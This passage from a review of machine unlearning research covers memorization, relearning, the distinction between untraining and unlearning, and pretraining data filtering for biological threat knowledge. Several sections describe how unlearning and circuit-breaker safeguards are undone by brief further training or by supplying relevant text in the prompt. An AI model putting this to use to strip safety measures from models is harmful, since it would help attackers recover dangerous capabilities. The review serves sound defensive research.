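| Full RUM | | | 0.965 |

The random groups are a control for the effect of handling fewer images at a time. They made all three methods worse, so smaller groups alone don't explain the benefit. For SalUn, part of the benefit came from the order of the steps. SalUn over-forgot the barely memorized images in the first step, and the later steps brought the model's accuracy on them back up.

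Zhao and colleagues describe full RUM as the best by far on both the tug-of-war score and a membership inference attack. But on the attack, SalUn with memorization groups came slightly closer to the retrained model, with a gap of 0.031 against 0.034 for full RUM. On the tug-of-war score, the confidence intervals of full RUM and of fine-tuning on memorization groups overlap. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, NegGrad+ was the best choice for every group, so choosing a method for each group added nothing. Splitting the data into groups still raised its score from 0.861 to 0.921.

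The researchers also adjusted each method's settings at every step so that its accuracy closely matched the retrained model's. The comparison is reasonably fair because they did this for every method. But a developer who had a retrained model would not need RUM, so the scores are probably higher than a developer could expect in practice.

RUM also needs the memorization scores, and *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* identifies the time needed to compute them as a severe limit on such methods. Zhao and colleagues replace them with a proxy, the probability the model assigns to an image's correct label, averaged over all training epochs. The model learns ordinary images early and unusual ones late, so a low average suggests memorization. The proxy's rank correlation with the memorization score was −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100, and RUM gained about as much with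 the proxy as with the real scores. On CIFAR-10, computing the proxy took about 17% as long as one retraining and 0.018% as long as computing the memorization scores, which implies that the exact scores take about as long as 950 retrainings.

### Whether the evidence separates the two factors

The tug-of-war score depends on accuracy gaps, and the attack is a population attack. In other work, Triantafillou and colleagues found that both are weak measures of forgetting. Zhao and colleagues partly address this by also counting the individual predictions that differ between the unlearned and retrained models. With no unlearning, 3.6% of predictions differed from the retrained model's for the low-memorization set and 7.3% for the high-memorization set, which fits the main result.

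But neither that count nor the memorization score measures confidence. A model might label someone's photograph correctly whether or not it was trained on it, but be noticeably more confident if it was. The photograph would then have a memorization score of zero, yet a per-example attack could still detect that it was used in training. Doing nothing may be fine when the aim is accurate predictions, but it is risky when somebody has asked for their data to be deleted.

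Another problem with the evidence for entanglement is that the more entangled sets were also more memorized. The average memorization score was 0.084 in the low-entanglement set, 0.134 in the medium set and 0.390 in the high set. Even with no unlearning, the model's tug-of-war score fell from 0.944 on the low set to 0.759 on the high set, although nothing had been done to it that could damage the retain set. The score fell because the retrained model, which serves as the target, was less accurate on the high forget set (77.3%) than on the low one (95.1%). At least part of the apparent effect of entanglement is therefore an effect of memorization.

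The evidence for memorization is stronger. All three memorization sets were highly entangled, with scores at least nine times that of the "high" set in the entanglement experiment. But the most memorized set was the least entangled of the three, and most methods still found it the hardest to unlearn, so entanglement can't explain that result. An experiment that held memorization fixed while varying entanglement would show whether entanglement has its own effect, but Zhao and colleagues leave the interaction between the two to future work.

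### Changing only part of the network

If a network stores what it memorized about an image in a few places, a developer might need to change only those. Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, including Triantafillou as last author, tested this idea in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (2025). They began with two hypotheses from earlier research about where memorization happens: in the layers closest to the output, or in a small number of channels (groups of weights that each compute one feature) scattered through the network.

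Neither approach worked well when applied directly. Resetting the layers closest to the output preserved test accuracy but left the model too accurate on the forget set. An existing procedure for finding the critical channels was slow and stopped after finding too few.

Their own method, Deletion by Example Localization (DEL), borrows from that procedure. It multiplies each weight by its gradient on the forget set to estimate how strongly the weight affects the model's output on those images. It then ranks whole channels by their highest-scoring weights, resets the top channels to fresh values, and fine-tunes them on the retain set.

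In the main CIFAR-10 test, the forget set was half the images from each of two classes, and DEL changed 30% of the weights. Its accuracy on the forget set differed from the retrained model's by 0.4 points, compared with 1.5 points for the best method that changed the whole network. Its test accuracy was 2.2 points below the retrained model's. The differences between the leading methods are small relative to the error margins, but a control experiment gives clearer evidence that the choice of weights matters. When only 16% of the weights could be changed, the gap in forget-set accuracy from the retrained model was 2.9 points for DEL's channels and 8.6 for randomly chosen ones.

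The evaluation also relied on accuracy and a basic attack. The retrained model was trained for 20 epochs and the original for 50, so a different retraining recipe might have given a different target. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues also cite a contrary result from Hase and colleagues, who found that locating a stored fact in a language model did not show which layer to edit.

### Difficulty in language models

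The best evidence that similarity to the retained data matters comes from a small translation model. In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) trained a 220-million-parameter model on English-German sentence pairs, then used gradient ascent to remove some of them. Examples unlike the rest of the data took more steps to remove, but removing them hardly affected translation quality. Removing ordinary examples quickly reduced quality. Training sentences similar to those removed were also forgotten, while similar sentences from outside the training data were almost unaffected.

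An example can be hard to unlearn because it takes many steps or because removing it does a lot of damage. The tug-of-war score combines these two different problems. Baluta and colleagues used plain gradient ascent, with no training on the retain set to limit the damage, so better methods might do less damage when removing ordinary examples.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, look for the causes of difficulty inside the model instead of in the data. They trace the *circuit* for each example, meaning the connections in the network that contribute most to its prediction. They also find circuits for two reference groups, one easy to unlearn and one hard. If an example's circuit has similarity $s_E$ to the easy circuit and $s_H$ to the hard one, its difficulty is

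$$\frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}.$$

With similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, the difficulty is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, which counts as fairly easy. Hard examples tended to use longer pathways closer to the model's output.

Cheng and colleagues tested the score on TOFU, a benchmark of made-up author biographies. Unlearning effectiveness, averaged over four methods, was 57.8 on the standard forget set, 43.7 on a set chosen to be hard and 61.1 on a set chosen to be easy. The result is partly circular, because they picked the reference groups by running an unlearning method and seeing which examples were hard to unlearn. The ranking also carried over to other methods, which is more informative.

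They also define hard examples differently from Zhao and colleagues, treating text that the model still predicts well after unlearning as highly memorized. But a model also predicts barely memorized text well when retrained without it, so by the retraining standard such text may need no unlearning. Made-up biographies reduce this problem because a retrained model couldn't know the invented facts, though it might still guess some of the wording. It is also unclear whether the findings hold for larger models. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most experiments had used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

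Memorization can also make unlearning possible, as Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*. They consider a developer who has the trained model and the forget set but not the retain set. Suppose a simple model stores only the largest number in its training data. The datasets {1, 2, 10} and {1, 9, 10} both produce the model 10. If the 10 must be deleted, the correct new model is 2 for the first dataset and 9 for the second, but the developer can't tell from the model which dataset it was trained on. Radić and colleagues prove that no forget-only method can handle such cases and keep the model useful. To support many different deletion requests, a model must have memorized enough of its training data to tell such datasets apart.

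## What this means for removing dangerous knowledge

A developer who wants a language model to know less about biological weapons usually has a collection of texts on the subject, but the model may have learned the same facts from thousands of other texts. The developer wants to remove those facts wherever the model learned them. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou and five co-authors argue that removing this knowledge is a different problem from deleting particular examples. Because researchers call both problems "unlearning", they often expect the wrong things of a method or test it incorrectly.

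### Untraining, and unlearning in the narrow sense

Triantafillou and her co-authors call the deletion of particular examples *untraining*. Its target is the retrained model, which saw everything except the forget set. They would reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole behaviour or body of knowledge that the forget set only samples. The target of unlearning in this narrow sense is a model that never saw any example of the behaviour. If $D_B$ contains every training example of behaviour $B$, and the forget set $D_f$ is part of it, the two targets are

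$$A(D \setminus D_f) \;\text{ (untraining)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad A(D \setminus D_B) \;\text{ (unlearning in the narrow sense)}.$$

The paper illustrates the difference with a dataset of shapes. The original model classifies all of them correctly, and the forget set holds two circles and a star. A model retrained without these three still gets the two circles right, because it can learn from several other circles, but it gets the star wrong because the dataset has fewer other stars. A perfectly untrained model would do the same. Perfect unlearning in the narrow sense would remove the concept of "being a circle or a star", so the model would get every circle and star wrong and every other shape right. If the forget set had contained all the circles and stars, untraining and unlearning would have had the same target.

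The model never memorized the two circles, so untraining them changes nothing. The same can happen with a whole subject. A model trained with differential privacy can't depend much on any one document, so untraining one document requires no change, however well the model knows the subject. (This holds only for small forget sets. In the simplest case, a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for one document becomes the much weaker $\varepsilon = 3$ for thirty.)

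Membership inference attacks are therefore the wrong test for dangerous knowledge. Suppose 10,000 training documents cover a subject and a developer unlearns 100 of them. Even a strong attack such as U-LiRA might find no trace of the 100, while the model still knows the subject from the other 9,900. The forget set may also come from outside the training data. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) reports that synthetic textbook chapters worked better than excerpts from the Harry Potter novels for removing knowledge of the novels. A membership test makes no sense for those chapters, because they were never in the training data. Such a test can also raise a false alarm by flagging suspiciously bad answers on the forgotten texts, which matter for privacy but not for keeping a model ignorant of weapons.

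Triantafillou and her co-authors argue that the two problems need different methods. They cite a 2024 study by Goel and colleagues on removing corrupted training data, in which methods designed for developers who have found all the corrupted examples failed badly when only some had been found. They also cite work by Li and colleagues (2025) on language models. After gradient ascent or a related method, the models stopped producing the exact text they had been trained to forget but still produced paraphrases of it. That might count as successful untraining, but it is a failure when the goal is to remove dangerous knowledge.

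The field already uses the terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", but the co-authors say these don't make clear whether they describe what the developer puts in or what comes out. Unlearning a set of documents can have no effect, remove only those documents' influence, or remove a whole concept. The co-authors mainly ask researchers to state precisely which problem they are solving, and they think shared definitions would also make results easier to compare. Someone who thinks clear problem statements make new terms unnecessary would disagree with them only about the need for shared definitions.

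Unlearning in the narrow sense requires a set of training examples that gave rise to the behaviour, and proponents of this definition acknowledge that some capabilities have no such set. An image model's ability to detect edges, for example, may come from almost every picture in its training data. Even when the set exists, a few samples don't determine what else belongs in it. A dozen papers on one virus could represent that virus, virology or scientific writing in general.

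The earlier findings about difficulty suggest that dangerous knowledge will be hard to remove, though most of them come from small image classifiers. Dangerous knowledge is often spread over many documents, so the model may barely depend on any one of them, and untraining a sample would do little. It is also mixed with legitimate science. In the position paper *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) give the example of virology, which people need for developing vaccines but could also use to make pathogens. If a model represents the two uses similarly, removing one will probably damage the other. Removing a detail found in only one obscure document may do little damage, as Baluta and colleagues found when they removed unusual sentences.

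### Knowledge that comes back

Even with the right forget set, a method may hide knowledge instead of deleting it. One sign is *relearning*, in which the knowledge returns after further training, sometimes on unrelated data. Researchers had seen this in language models, but it is hard to interpret there because nobody can list every document that taught a model a subject, and a capable model may work out facts it never read. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues therefore studied image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted* (NeurIPS 2025), with Triantafillou as last author. Because the classifiers were small, they could compare every method with a retrained model.

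They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used SCRUB and other methods to unlearn 500 unusual photographs of airplanes. Then they trained each unlearned model for ten more epochs on the retain set alone. In other runs, they added 10 or 100 of the forgotten photographs and measured accuracy on the rest. They chose unusual photographs because a retrained model recognises nearly all ordinary ones, which would hide any relearning.

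The retrained model got just under half of the forgotten photographs right, and the extra training barely changed that. SCRUB, random relabelling and circuit breakers (a method that changes how the network represents the forget set) also brought accuracy down to around 50%. After the extra training, models unlearned with these methods got nearly 100% right, even though that training included none of the forgotten photographs. Since training on the retain set barely helped the retrained model, the information must still have been in the other models' weights.

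A basic membership inference attack did not detect this. It was 51.6% accurate against the SCRUB model and 52.2% against the retrained one, both close to guessing, though a stronger attack might have found more. The researchers also tried TAR, which was designed to make language models resist this kind of further training, but it added no resistance here.

Siddiqui and colleagues then looked for properties of the weights that predicted relearning. One was the distance between the original weights $\theta_o$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$, or $\lVert\theta_u-\theta_o\rVert_2$. Models that relearned easily had moved only a short way. Another was what happens on the straight line between the two models:

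$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_o + t\,\theta_u, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Accuracy collapses partway along the line between the weights of the original and retrained models, but not along the line between those of the original and SCRUB models, which suggests that SCRUB only adjusted the original solution. The distance the weights moved predicted resistance to relearning better than the drop in accuracy did. One new method created a clear drop but moved the weights little, and it resisted relearning less well than the methods that moved them further.

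This led to two methods that move the weights away from the original. *Weight Distortion* adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. *Weight Dist Reg* adds a term to the training objective that maximises the distance from the original weights. The table compares Weight Distortion on CIFAR-10 with an older method, fine-tuning on the retain set with *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks the weights. "After" means after the extra training on the retain set.

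| Method | Epochs of unlearning | Forget-set accuracy before (%) | Forget-set accuracy after (%) | Test accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 100 | 41.8 | 66.1 | 92.8 |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5 | 61.1 | 90.1 |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8 | 58.6 | 89.6 |

Weight Distortion needed one epoch to gain most of its resistance, compared with 300 epochs for the original training. But it lost test accuracy, and its forget-set accuracy still ended up roughly ten points above the retrained model's. Given 100 epochs, the older method allowed more relearning but kept about three points more test accuracy. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same trade-off across methods, with the most resistant ones having the lowest test accuracy. The results also depend on tuning, since Weight Dist Reg lost its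 resistance on a larger network, ResNet-34, when the researchers reused its ResNet-18 settings.

### Relearning in language models

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Distance Is Not Enough* that relearning happens in language models, but they do not confirm that distance predicts it well. They unlearned made-up author biographies from two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and scored how much of the forgotten text each model could still reproduce. RMU, a method that changes a model's internal representations, lowered this score to 0.105 in the smaller model. Further training on the retain set alone raised it to 0.412, while a retrained model stayed at about 0.06. The effect varied widely, and with another method in the larger model the score rose only from 0.082 to 0.108.

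Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between how far the weights moved and how much the model relearned was −0.36, where −1 would be perfect prediction. When Chen and colleagues left out the models made with their own method, the correlation weakened to −0.10. They argue that which weights change matters more than how far they move. Random damage can move the weights a long way without removing any specific knowledge.

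Their alternative first estimates how important each weight is for the forget set compared with the retain set. For a weight $W_{ij}$ whose input has average activity $x^f_j$ on forget text and $x^r_j$ on retain text, the importances are

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^f_j}{x^r_j}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^r_j}{x^f_j}$$

If we leave out a small constant that prevents division by zero, a weight of 0.5 whose input has an activity of 4 on forget text and 1 on retain text has $F = 2$ and $R = 0.125$, so changing it should mostly affect the forget set. The score is high when the largest changes fall on weights with high $F$ and low $R$. Further training moves a weight only if its input is active, so training on retain text can hardly undo changes to weights that respond only to forget text. The score's correlation with relearning was −0.78, or −0.74 without the researchers' own method.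 However, the score mainly separates methods that change selected weights from methods that change nearly all of them, and it is of little use for comparing methods within the second group.

Their own method sets the selected weights to zero. They tested it on a 14-billion-parameter model with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The original model answered 58.3% of the cybersecurity questions correctly. RMU reduced this to 47.9%, but further training on harmless data raised it to 55.2%, undoing about 70% of the reduction. The new method reduced the score to 42.9%, and the same training did not raise it again (it was 41.7% afterward). But the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 78.8% to 66.8%, and 41.7% is still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

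Unlearned models don't always relearn what they forgot. *UNO* (2025) tested unlearned image generators by training them briefly on examples of the forgotten class. On MNIST, the unlearned models then produced fewer forgotten digits than the retrained model, but results on other datasets were very different. This evidence is weak because each figure comes from a single run, but it shows that results from one dataset may not carry over to another.

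### What removal can't prevent

Even if a developer removes every trace of a subject from a model's weights, a user can paste a document about it into the prompt, and a capable model can use the information. Researchers call this "ununlearning". It can happen even when the unlearning method works perfectly, because a model retrained without the subject can also learn from its prompt. Unlearning therefore gives less protection as models get better at learning from context. The developer would still need to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

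Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a model might reconstruct a dangerous capability without outside information, by combining harmless facts that the developer left in place. This limits what unlearning in the narrow sense can achieve, because its target is a model that never saw the dangerous examples, and such a model might still be able to work out their content.

Bogen, Cooper and many co-authors, including Triantafillou, make a related argument for lawyers and policymakers in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), a version of which appeared at NeurIPS in 2025. They distinguish *removal*, which eliminates the influence of particular training data on the weights, from *suppression*, which stops certain content from appearing in the outputs. An image generator retrained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still produce something that looks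 like him, because it can generalise from other pictures. Removal works on identifiable pieces of data, not on knowledge such as how to synthesize a toxic molecule.

Suppression targets the output directly, but a filter can't anticipate everything people might do with an answer that looks harmless. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance, though they accept it may help in limited ways. Their distinction also explains why a method can suit one purpose and not another. Someone who asks a company to delete their data may not care what the model says about them, while a developer worried about weapons cares mostly about what the model can help people do.

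### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

The best evidence that removal can still be worthwhile comes from filtering the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged documents making up about 8.4% of the pretraining data. One version dropped all of these documents. In another, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored those it judged harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the training compute.

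These filtered models are close to the target of unlearning in the narrow sense, since they never saw most of the relevant examples. When the prompt left out the answer options, they did no better than chance on the biology questions in WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of related text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training. Earlier studies had usually undone such safeguards within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breakers in the unfiltered model.

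The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model mostly prevented this, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find such a text can also read it without the model, so the model may provide little extra help. A filtered model that can still use supplied text could even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could give trusted researchers access to a restricted database.

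The evidence is limited because WMDP tests related facts rather than the ability to build a weapon, and because the models were small and lightly trained compared with commercial systems. Filtering also has to catch nearly every relevant document. If it misses too many, the developer has to filter again and retrain. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training on deliberately false biology texts, which gave no clear benefit over filtering alone.

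In their position paper, Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that developers should combine controls on training data, the model's weights and the deployed system. Filters on training data miss some documents, further training can reverse changes to the weights, and users who download a model can switch off any controls around it. The researchers think filtering is the strongest defence for models that anyone can download, and that controls on the deployed system are the best way to stop a model from piecing together dangerous knowledge from harmless facts.

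They also answer the objection that removal is futile because knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to take out cleanly. They accept that perfect removal is difficult, but argue that making the knowledge harder to recover would still stop most attackers, who have limited resources. How convincing this is depends on how much harder recovery becomes. Many current unlearning methods make it only slightly harder, since a short period of ordinary training can undo them. Filtering makes it much harder, but the longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, so they don't show how a filtered model would hold up against a well-funded attacker. Filtering also can't help with a model that a company has already trained, unless the company is willing to retrain it.
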